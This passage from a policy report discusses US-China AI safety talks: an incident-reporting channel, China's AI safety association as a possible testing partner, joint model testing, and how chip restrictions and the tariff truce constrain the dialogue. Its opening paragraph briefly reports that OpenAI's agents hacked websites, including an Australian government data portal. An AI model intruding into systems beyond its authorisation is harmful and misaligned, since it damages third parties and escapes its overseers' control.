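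A bilateral channel also excludes other states. One of the websites that OpenAI's agents hacked was an Australian government data portal, and a channel between the United States and China would not have warned Australia. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That would include Australia, but reporting an attack in progress through the UN would be slow. Smaller states could get more from asking both governments for the notices they would send each other.

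The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The topic fits RAND's advice, because governments can compare developers' duties without exchanging test questions. It would also give them something concrete to discuss, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have now adopted their own release restrictions.

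### China's safety association as a testing partner

American and Chinese testers could also work together directly. The natural Chinese counterpart to CAISI and AISI would be the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, but as of June 2025 it did not test models itself. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, find that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, and its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

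Some of its members do test models. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy for information technology. Some of their tests resemble foreign ones, such as checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and his co-authors say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. CAISI would probably have to deal with one of these members for the technical work and with CnAISDA for the diplomacy. An agreement with either would not bind DeepSeek.

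Joint testing exists among other countries. An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024 without China, has run several exercises. In one, led by Singapore, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin. CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, together, but without a Chinese partner. No joint test by American and Chinese government bodies appears to be public.

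In a modest first joint test, both sides could download the same open-weight model, run the same harmless public benchmark and compare scores. They would reveal almost nothing and would learn whether their measurements agree, which they need to know before either can rely on the other's results. Going further would be harder because CAISI can already examine published Chinese weights on its own. Beijing would therefore gain more from full joint testing, and Washington would probably want something in return, such as access to models that Chinese developers have not published.

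### Talks and restrictions side by side

So far, restrictions have not stopped the dialogue. On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for the September talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The order against DeepSeek followed three days later. China proposed its licences for model exports three weeks after the Washington summit. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

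Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, also heads the department that directed and wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Cui Fan, the Beijing trade professor, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent's remarks support this reading, since he said in the same interview that American laboratories need to keep their lead.

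Restrictions may still have limited what the talks achieved. Chinese officials spent part of the 2024 Geneva meeting protesting against American technology controls. In November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A government that expects new sanctions is unlikely to describe its developers' weaknesses in detail. Outsiders cannot tell how much more the two sides would have shared without the chip dispute.

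A more immediate weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations. The two governments' tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If it lapses and the trade meetings stop, the AI sessions could stop too, even if neither government objects to talking about AI. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could give the incident channel its own staff and written rules and move it outside the trade talks, so that it would still work during the kind of crisis it is meant for.
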